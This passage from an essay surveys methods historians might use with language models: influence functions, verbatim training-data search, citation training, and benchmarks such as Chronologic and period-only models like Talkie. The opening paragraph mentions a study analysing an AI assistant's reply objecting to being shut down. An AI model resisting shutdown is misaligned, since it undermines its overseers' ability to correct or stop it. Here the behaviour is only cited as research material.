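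The real calculation involves billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate H. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They examined a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared words such as "existing" with the reply, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential texts included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks why its crew has to leave.

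Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many training texts rather than concentrated in a few. It fell almost to zero when a text had the key phrases in the opposite order, which fits the reversal curse. They could search only part of the training data, and they warn that influence functions are a poor match for the effect of actually changing the data and retraining.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method did poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues point out further problems. The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest possible loss, which it rarely does, and chance variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one text. Also, if a thousand pages state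 that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, removing any one changes almost nothing, as with repeated passages in a context.

To test influence functions, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the texts that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the model trained on those texts learned it, the researchers knew the knowledge came from them and could check whether influence functions gave them high scores. The high-scoring texts were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

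Researchers have reported two discouraging results about tracing facts. In one, ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at finding training texts that stated a fact. In the other, texts that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that this gap between the texts that influence a claim and the texts that state it narrows with scale.

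The gap isn't necessarily an error. A page about the Polish parliament could make "Warsaw" more probable without ever calling it the capital, and an accurate measure of influence should include that page, even though it would be useless in a footnote. Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of GPU time to confirm its results by retraining.

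### OLMoTrace: matching the words

The Allen Institute for AI takes a simpler approach with its OLMo models, whose training data are public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. For the largest of these models, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes only about 4.5 seconds per answer because an index lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows, so software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

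The tool first finds the longest matches between an answer and the training documents, then keeps those that are longest and have the rarest words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in tests, yields up to 23 matches. For each match, the tool shows as many as ten documents, ranked by how closely they fit the whole conversation. When a model generated "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could open a training document with those words and, in most cases, follow a link to the original web page.

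Liu and colleagues warn that these matching documents are neither causes of the answer nor citations for it. If a phrase occurs in 10,000 documents, the ten on display are a random selection, and the model would almost certainly have generated the same words without them. A match may also be a stock phrase unrelated to the claim. Conversely, a model may learn a fact from a German letter and state it in English, which leaves no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness with computer code. Renaming the variables broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

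A match is still useful to a historian. If a striking sentence in the output also appears in a 1911 encyclopaedia, the model did not originate it, and the historian can read the entry. The lack of a match doesn't show that the idea is new.

### Training a model to name its sources

Another approach is to train the model to name the document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had a label made from parts of their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion weights on the labelled documents, then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and add the right label, and the other half to test it.

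The best version answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of label was right for 47.3% of those answers. With random eight-digit numbers as labels, that share was 39.8%. The results depended heavily on where the label appeared during training. Putting it once at the end of each document did not work, apparently because the model linked it to the document as a whole rather than to each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked, but increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A compromise was to put the label at the end and train the model to reproduce the rest of the document before giving the label.

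Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real documents, with titles as labels. Adding the title to each document helped little. Results were much better when they also generated seven times as much new text, including questions about named documents and answers that cited several documents at once. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct, for Qwen2.5-7B. The right-hand column shows GPT-4.1, which had a few examples in its prompt but no special training.

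| Source documents | Titles added | Titles and generated text | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Other web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Newly invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy when answering questions about the scientific papers, but it named none of the right papers. It was better at naming Wikipedia articles, perhaps because their titles are usually the names of their subjects and so are easy to guess. Guessing doesn't fully explain the trained model's results, because in a separate test on the invented documents, about 40% of its citations were correct even when many other titles looked like a better fit.

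Two-thirds of the citations were still wrong, and the scores measure whether a document supports the claim, not whether the claim came from it. In Khalifa and colleagues' invented world, each fact appears in only one document, so the right label is also the true origin. With a real scientific discovery, the model may have learned the fact from a news story during its original pretraining. When it names the paper, it may have learned which title goes with the fact, much as a retrieval system attaches a passage that agrees with a claim. Few researchers have tried this kind of training. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found that 72% of the methods for attributing claims to what a model learned in training changed neither the model's design nor its training data.

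### What each method requires

| Method | What it estimates | What it requires | Use with a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing passages | How much each passage raises a claim's probability | Control of the context, and the model's probabilities | Roughly, by asking many times |
| Changing a fact in the passages | Whether the answer follows the passages | Control of the context | Yes |
| Influence functions | How a missing training text would change a claim's probability | The weights, the training texts and a great deal of computing | No |
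| OLMoTrace | Which training texts share the answer's wording | An index of all the training texts | No |
| Training to cite | Which document the model links to a fact | A model that the scholar can train, and labelled documents | Only for texts the scholar adds, if the company offers fine-tuning |

A scholar who supplies the passages can test whether any chatbot is drawing on them by changing a fact in them. If a historian changes 1848 to 1851 throughout the passages and the answer changes too, the model took the date from them. The historian can also approximate the removal test without seeing any probabilities by asking the question 100 times with the passage and 100 times without it. In the Hamburg example, the date should appear in about 92 of the answers with the passage and about 5 of the answers without it.

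Tracing a claim into pretraining is much harder, because it requires the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither the training data nor the weights of their leading commercial models. Anyone can download Llama or Qwen and compute gradients, but Meta and Alibaba have not published the training texts, so there is nothing to compare the gradients with. Only a few fully open models, such as OLMo, allow a complete search of their training data.

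Fine-tuning is a partial exception, since a scholar who fine-tunes a model has every text used in that round. If the set is small, the scholar can run the removal test directly. Underwood and colleagues paid $29.50 to tune GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages, so repeating the training once without each passage would cost about $5,900. If the passages came from ten authors, leaving out one author at a time would take ten runs and cost $295. This would probably also be more informative, because the effect of a single passage is rarely large enough to distinguish from chance differences between runs. But these runs can't trace a claim that came from the original model's pretraining.

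Retrieval has an advantage over training because a scholar can easily check the link beside a sentence, though the link does not by itself establish where the sentence came from.

### Why origin matters when the source supports the claim

A letter dated 1848 is evidence for that date no matter how the model arrived at it. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they say that a passage lacks confirmatory power if it agrees with a claim it didn't produce. But when the model didn't draw its claim from the passage it cites, the reader has no assurance that it took the other passages into account. Suppose a search finds five passages, three that date an event to 1848 and two that date it to 1851. A model that learned 1851 in training can cite one of the two, and the citation will pass a check for support. A model that had worked from the passages should have reported 1848, or at least the disagreement.

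Whether two statements count as independent evidence also depends on their origins. Suppose a historian thinks 1848 and 1851 are equally likely dates for an event, and consults sources that are each right nine times out of ten. If one source gives 1848, the odds for that date become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If a second source reached the same date independently, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the second source copied the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

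Suppose a library catalogue and a model without search both give the date 1848. If the model learned the date from the catalogue, or from web pages that copied it, there is still only one source. The historian can't check this with a closed model, so it is safest to give the model's agreement no weight. The same applies when two models agree, because both may have trained on the same page.

Credit also depends on a claim's origin. A model may reproduce an argument from a little-known dissertation and cite a textbook that restates it, in which case the citation supports the claim but credits the wrong person. Sindlinger and colleagues list credit and payment for rights holders among the possible uses of tracing training data. Present methods are a poor basis for both uses, because influence is usually spread over many texts and word-for-word matching finds only arguments repeated in their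 original wording.

Origin matters most for claims that no single source can settle. One example is the claim in Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's generated syntheses that the public mood about automation changed in 1964. No letter states this, so a historian has to judge it partly by its origin. The historian could use a version of the fact-changing test, moving the date of every letter forward by three years, removing references to datable events, and asking the model again. If the turning point moved to 1967, the claim came from the letters, and historians could debate whether those letters were a fair sample. If it stayed at 1964, the model had probably learned the date in training, and the historian should look for earlier work that proposes it before presenting it as a discovery.

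## Whether a model can speak for a period or an author

When a historian asks a model to answer as a physician of 1850, the answer itself is meant to be the evidence, so there is no cited source to check. Researchers have tested how closely such imitations match genuine text, using one philosopher and a century of English print. Models have improved a great deal since the first tests, but software can still identify most of their imitations, and even a good imitation may be weak evidence of what people believed.

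### An imitation of Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of a living author, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each of them four times. The researchers did not select the best of the model's answers. They showed people all five answers to a question and asked which was Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

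Experts on Dennett's work picked out his own answer 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, at 48%, while ordinary participants did little better than chance.

The experts chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time. The other 49% of their choices were spread over four machine answers, about 12% each on average, so a typical machine answer was much less convincing than the real one. GPT-3 is long out of date, and a current model would probably fool more people.

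Even a perfect score would show only that the model's answers read like Dennett's. A philosopher's view of free will should stay much the same from one day to the next, but a model might defend the opposite view on another attempt. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warned against treating the model's output as the author's own views. They could compare that output with the answers Dennett himself gave before his death in 2024.

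### Prompting and fine-tuning for the prose of 1905–1914

To judge whether a model can speak for a whole period, researchers have to compare its output with surviving texts. In their 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, stated the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. The prompts included either one example of period prose or twenty. Software trained to date American prose then estimated a date for each continuation.

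The researchers compared the distribution of estimated dates for the continuations with that for authentic passages, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less. The divergence was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. Most of the continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages and their continuations, the divergence fell to 0.002.

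The dating software probably relied on coarse features of style, so they also tested human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and another was on beriberi, which many writers blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question to fit each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the questions and answers. They always tested it on questions left out of training.

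At first, three experts judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. They accepted 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 48% of those from the original GPT-4o-mini. But they found the task difficult and agreed only moderately with one another. Some answers required research into what people knew in 1914, and others raised questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

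A second group of experts had the easier task of picking out the authentic passage when it was shown beside the three machine answers. They chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Of the 128 choices that went to one of those two, 83 (65%) went to the authentic passage, compared with the roughly half expected if the imitation were perfect. The experts could therefore tell the two apart more often than chance, even though the fine-tuned model's answers had fooled the software.

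### The questions in *Chronologic*

The 2025 study covered ten years of prose and tested models that are now old. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. The texts include diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels, among them books published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. The researchers avoided famous works, which a model might have memorised. To check for memorisation, they removed obscure names from 16 of the books and asked four models to restore them. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

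The questions fall into three groups:

- 359 cloze questions, in which the model has to supply a missing phrase, clause or sentence.
- 273 generation questions, which ask for a short passage that fits a period and a social position, or for a line of dialogue that suits a character.
- 234 knowledge questions, which cover facts, reasoning and the limits of what people knew. One asks about the ferrite rod antenna from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. The right response is "insufficient information", because such antennas did not exist until the 1940s.

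Each question comes with a frame describing the source. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and its frame specifies a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, a physician and nationalist. The authentic answer says that Indians were the first to introduce Western education and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous minute. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government, which gives Macaulay the credit. Both are authentic prose of the period, but only the first fits Basu, so a model that produced a generic "Victorian" answer would fail.

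### How the free answers are scored

Models can take the test by writing their own answers. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with the authentic one, without being told which is which. The model's answer passes if Claude rates it at least as good as the authentic one.

The other 346 questions, including all those on generation, have many acceptable answers, so Underwood and colleagues use a graded scale. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model's answer with each authentic answer and each prepared wrong one. The software then gives every answer a strength, θ, chosen so that the results fit this formula as well as possible:

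p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

One question asks what an American army engineer would have said in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, against 1.40 for the weaker of two authentic passages, so under the formula it had a 4.5% chance of beating that passage. The answer contained the phrase "until rifled technology matures further", which probably counted against it because an engineer in 1861 could not have been so sure how the technology would develop. A paragraph that Claude Opus 5 wrote as one of the wrong answers had a strength of 1.34, almost level with the weaker authentic passage.

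The software converts these strengths into scores and sets an average authentic answer at 90 out of 100. Six people compared 90 pairs of answers to check the ranking. They agreed with it 69% of the time and with one another 67% of the time. Because the judges are Claude models, the published results include no models from Anthropic.

Two further programs score style. One estimates the date of a passage, and the date fidelity score compares its estimate for an answer with its estimates for authentic passages of similar age and length. The other is trained to recognise machine imitations, and it produces the authenticity score, which measures how closely the answers resemble human writing of the period. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

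| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| Talkie-1930, base model | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

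Talkie-1930 is a model whose developers tried to train it only on text from before 1931. Its chat version has also had instruction tuning.

### What fine-tuning gained and lost

Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 questions and answers from 160 other books of the period. Style changed the most. The model's answers had looked about 27 years too modern on average, and fine-tuning reduced this to about 3 years. Its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4, but the researchers advise against relying much on that score because fine-tuning seems to raise it easily.

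The change in content was less favourable. The generation score rose by 9.8 points. By their estimate, this means readers would prefer the fine-tuned model's answer about 55% of the time, but a gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. The 6.2-point drop in the knowledge score is also small compared with the margins of error. The cloze score fell from 65.6 to 38.9, even though the training examples included cloze questions, and that fall is far too large to be chance. A reader who judged the two versions by their prose would therefore trust the wrong one to work out what a missing sentence should say.

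GPT-6 Astra, with no fine-tuning, did better than either version on all three kinds of question. Its answers looked only 4 years too modern on average, compared with 79 for GPT-4o. The 2025 finding that prompting fails to give period style is out of date, at least as measured by dating software. Scores for generation have risen just as quickly, from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6.

The best generation scores are still well below the 90 that an average authentic answer receives, and the authenticity program easily recognises the answers as machine-written. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate the differences between old and modern prose. In the nineteenth-century fiction these models generate, characters say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women are excessively pious. This is a particular danger for historians, because the exaggerated features are the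 ones they are most likely to notice and quote.

When reasoning models were shown one of their own poor answers beside an authentic one, they chose the authentic answer between 71% and 84% of the time. A scholar could therefore have a model generate several answers and reject the weakest, though this is unlikely to remove every exaggeration.

### Why Talkie leads on likelihood

In the other way of giving the test, software calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of the authentic answer and of each wrong answer, without having the model generate any text. It then records which answer the model makes most probable. The table shows how often that answer was authentic.

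| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| The same design trained on modern web pages | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on books of 1875–1924 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

Talkie comes first here, although it came last among the models in the previous table. An example from Underwood and colleagues shows why most clearly. It pairs a sentence from an 1888 medical textbook, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular ..." with a current model's version, "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation."

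Suppose a modern model gives the tokens of the old sentence a typical probability of 0.1 and those of the new one 0.3, and so fails the likelihood test. If someone asks it to write like an 1888 textbook, however, it can first generate notes on how such textbooks were written and then produce a convincing sentence, which is enough to pass a generation test. A model trained on old books might give the two sentences probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and pass the likelihood test, but be unable to follow a complicated instruction. Talkie's base model made the authentic answer most probable on 39.5% of the cloze questions, but scored only 1.5 when it had to write the answers itself.

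Modern models did worse than guessing on many of these questions. Each question had between three and seven wrong answers, so guessing would usually succeed between 12% and 25% of the time. Language models had written many of the wrong answers, and modern models assigned higher probability to the style of those answers than to authentic prose.

Further training removed much of this handicap. Qwen's cloze score rose from 8.6% to 36.2% after it was trained on 119 books, mostly as raw text. This is close to Talkie's score, though Qwen was trained on only a tiny fraction as much old text. Generation improved much less, which suggests that Qwen learned the general style of the period more than the differences between individual writers.

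Underwood and colleagues suggest a use for the likelihood score that a chatbot can't serve. They would take advice from a 1910 book on manners and measure how probable each statement becomes as the frame changes from one decade, country or genre to another. This might show that novels treated something as normal while books on manners still condemned it. The method only works if the model's probabilities match those of the period's writing, and Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is good enough yet. Talkie's 24.9% on generation, about what guessing among four answers would give, supports that conclusion.

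OpenAI's models are missing from the second table because measuring likelihoods is difficult with closed models. A scholar who wants to study probabilities therefore needs an open model, even if a commercial one writes better imitations.

### Answers in the wrong context

A model might do well in *Chronologic* because it writes competently about the past, without using the description, or frame, of the particular writer it is meant to imitate. To check, Underwood and colleagues shuffled the frames. They gave GPT-5.4 the original questions with the wrong frames, so a question about Basu might come with the frame for an American fashion magazine.

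| GPT-5.4 | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct frames | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| Shuffled frames | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |

The frames affect the answers, especially on generation. But even with the wrong frames, the model scored 54.3 on generation, more than GPT-4.1 scored with the right ones, before or after fine-tuning. Much of a high score must therefore come from general ability and from clues in the question. A historian studying how Quakers differed from Anglicans in the 1860s can't assume that a model with a good overall score captures that difference. She could run the same check by asking each question with the two descriptions swapped. If the answers hardly change, they aren't evidence about either group.

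### Models trained only on old text

All the GPT models in these tests had trained on modern text before anyone prompted or fine-tuned them. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, argue that this makes them unsuitable for some historical questions, because no prompt can remove a model's knowledge of what happened later. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the Second World War. They have trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, with 4 billion weights each, on 80 billion tokens of text. Each model's training text stops at a different date between 1913 and 1946. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) similarly argues that a limit imposed by training differs in kind from one that a model role-plays.

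The difference matters most for questions about expectations. Suppose a historian asks whether people in 1913 thought a European war was likely. A modern model can imitate a confident newspaper editor of 1913, but its training data include a century of writing about the war and its causes. If its editor mentions tension in the Balkans, the historian can't tell whether that reflects what newspapers stressed at the time or what later historians thought important.

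The best direct evidence that this kind of hindsight survives fine-tuning comes from research on how word meanings change. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) divided books from 1750 to 1940 into five periods and took 10 million tokens from each. For each period, they trained a small model from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same text. They then gave the models example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary* with a word missing near the end, and checked whether that word was among each model's 100 most probable completions.

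A model of 1750–1820 should fail on meanings that arose later. One sentence was about police towing a car to a "pound", a sense the dictionary dates to 1970. The model fine-tuned for 1750–1820 ranked "pound" first, while the model trained from scratch did not rank it in its top 100.

Stronger models complete more sentences of every kind, so Fittschen and colleagues corrected for ability:

corrected leakage = share of later meanings completed / share of earlier meanings completed

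If a fine-tuned model completed 30% of the later meanings and 60% of the earlier ones, its corrected leakage would be 0.5. A weaker model that completed 5% of the later meanings and 25% of the earlier ones would score 0.2. In the reported results, the fine-tuned models still leaked more after this correction.

A model's success on a later meaning does not always show that it has seen later text. The model for 1750–1820 ranked "silver" highly in a sentence about medals, but the sentence had just mentioned gold. It also completed "the end of the line" in a figurative sense that dates from 1948, although that construction never appeared in its training text. Writers of the time already used "line" for families and for soldiers, and those uses may have been enough for the model to complete the phrase.

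The small models' completions also suggested a piece of history that fine-tuning obscured. One test sentence was about pigs with a disease people called "cholera". The table gives the rank of that word among each model's completions, averaged over three training runs for the models trained from scratch.

| Period | Trained from scratch | Llama 3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1750–1820 | 12 | 18 |
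| 1820–1850 | Below 100 | 19 |
| 1850–1880 | 49 | 11 |
| 1880–1910 | 79 | 14 |
| 1910–1940 | Below 100 | 11 |

"Cholera" once covered various intestinal illnesses in people and animals, and later came to mean one human disease caused by a particular bacterium. This change shows up unevenly in the models trained from scratch and barely at all in the fine-tuned ones. A result from a single sentence is weak evidence, but Fittschen and colleagues then found the same narrowing in the words near "cholera" in the training texts, which a historian can read.

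A university can afford this approach, since training each small model took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, compared with about eight hours for fine-tuning. The small models were less fluent, scoring between 0.70 and 0.74 on a grammar test, while the fine-tuned ones scored between 0.81 and 0.84.

### Keeping the present out

Larger models need far more old text, and modern material slips in with it, for example through a new introduction to an old book. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English. They filtered out documents that seemed too recent, but the model can still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

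This weakens the answers that have attracted most attention as evidence of what people thought at the time. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Talkie's training data included some facts about the war, so its answer may not reflect the outlook of 1930.

Turning a base model into a chatbot introduces more modern influences. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. To make it follow instructions better, they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this training, a smaller version produced lists like those on a modern website.

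In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions to keep later knowledge out of TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion weights trained on texts from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the scanned books. When they taught the model to follow instructions, every answer in the training set could use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Claude Opus still wrote the first thousand instructions, though people checked them for later knowledge.

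They tested the cutoff by measuring how surprising the model found descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025:

surprise = −ln p(description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, so the measure is the average number of bits per byte. An 80-byte description with a total loss of 69 would have a surprise of about 1.24 bits per byte. For TypewriterLM and similar models, surprise rose after the cutoff, while for Llama 3.1 8B it stayed fairly flat. The test is useful for detecting a general leak, but an average over many events could hide a few leaked facts.

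Models trained without modern text are also less capable. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% correctly and Talkie 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3, a modern model with only 4 billion weights. Some of the gap comes from poor transcription of scanned books. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Work on period models is no longer confined to English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918.

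Underwood and colleagues doubt that keeping a model ignorant of the present is the best way to make a convincing historical chatbot. They cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that understanding the past means bringing its outlook together with one's own. A model that can compare the two outlooks may be better at noticing its own anachronisms, as the reasoning models were. This is a good argument for a chatbot meant for students, but it doesn't help a historian who wants to know what people expected before a war, because the model's knowledge of later events spoils the evidence.

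### Which year does Talkie speak from?

The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, is enthusiastic about such models. But in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, on the blog Res Obscura, he gives several reasons not to treat Talkie as a person from 1930. When he asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. In one answer, the president of the United States was Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. In another, it was James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him.

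A cutoff fixes only the latest date a model's text can come from. Talkie's training data span many decades, and nothing in its training makes it answer from the perspective of the last one. *Chronologic* found that when questions specified a date, the chat version's answers erred in the other direction, looking about 13 years too modern on average. This may be because publishers produced more books towards the end of the period. Training a separate model for each period, as Fittschen does, would reduce the problem but divide already scarce text into smaller portions.

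The choice of training material also affects the persona a model adopts. Breen notes that the etiquette manuals moved the chat version towards late Victorian polite society, although the base model had plenty of text from the 1920s. When he asked 70 copies about themselves, the answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. He suggests training versions on court records or apothecaries' manuals instead. Comparing their answers would at least show a historian how much of Talkie's "period" outlook came from the etiquette manuals.

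Breen objects most strongly to chatbots that offer a conversation with Abraham Lincoln. A modern model told to act like Lincoln uses some old-fashioned words but is otherwise a modern chatbot. A model trained on old text would sound more authentic, but its answer to a question about Lincoln's private reasons for emancipation would be historical fiction, because his published words don't give it access to thoughts he never wrote down.

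### From texts to people

In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Poibeau (2026) makes the objection more general. Poibeau argues that historical models model the texts that survive rather than simulate past minds or populations, and that those texts depend on who could write, what kinds of writing people published, and what libraries kept. Poibeau proposes a validity ladder with three rungs, for claims about texts, discourse, and populations. The table places a claim about contagion on each rung, with the kind of evidence that would support it.

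| Rung | Sample claim | Evidence needed beyond the model |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Medical journals of 1845–1855 mention ships and ports unusually often when they discuss contagion | A count in the journals, including pages left out of training |
| Discursive | Medical writers of those years could recommend isolating the sick without accepting contagion | Close reading of journals, pamphlets and lectures by writers on different sides |
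| Population-level | Most physicians in 1850 rejected contagion | Evidence about physicians who published nothing, such as letters, hospital rules and votes in medical societies |

A model can usefully support the first claim. If it makes "port" more probable after "contagion" than after "fever" on pages it has never trained on, it has probably learned a real pattern in the journals. *Chronologic*'s likelihood score tests this kind of match.

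The second claim is about what writers in a certain position could say and how they argued for it. The generation questions in *Chronologic* come closest to testing this, since a good answer has to suit a particular writer. But a convincing passage shows only that a model can put the argument into period prose. The historian still has to find evidence that people made that argument.

The third claim goes beyond what these tests measure. Suppose that one physician in twenty published on contagion, and a perfect model of their writing shows that 60% of them rejected it. Those who rejected it in print make up 3% of all physicians. The other 95% published no view, so even with a perfect model, the share of all physicians who rejected contagion could be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

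The psychologist Michael Varnum, who has proposed using historical models to study the psychology of past populations, accepts that the models' training data favour elite and educated people. He told Scientific American that researchers might adjust the models' responses using what is known about social class in modern populations, or compare the responses with other historical records. The adjustment assumes that class affected people's outlook in 1850 much as it does now, and whether it did is often what a historian wants to find out. The comparison with other records is more promising. If hospital rules and the votes of medical societies agree with the model, the historian has a reasonable case about physicians, though the rules and votes provide most of the evidence.

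Poibeau's ladder doesn't include single authors, but the same distinction applies to them. A historian can check whether a model has captured the vocabulary of Dennett's books, and perhaps the kinds of argument he used, but a claim about how he would have answered a new question is a claim about his mind. Breen suggests a more modest use for a model fine-tuned on the work of Athanasius Kircher, the seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar. A historian could ask it which authorities to cite on volcanoes or magnetism, then check whether Kircher cited them in his books.
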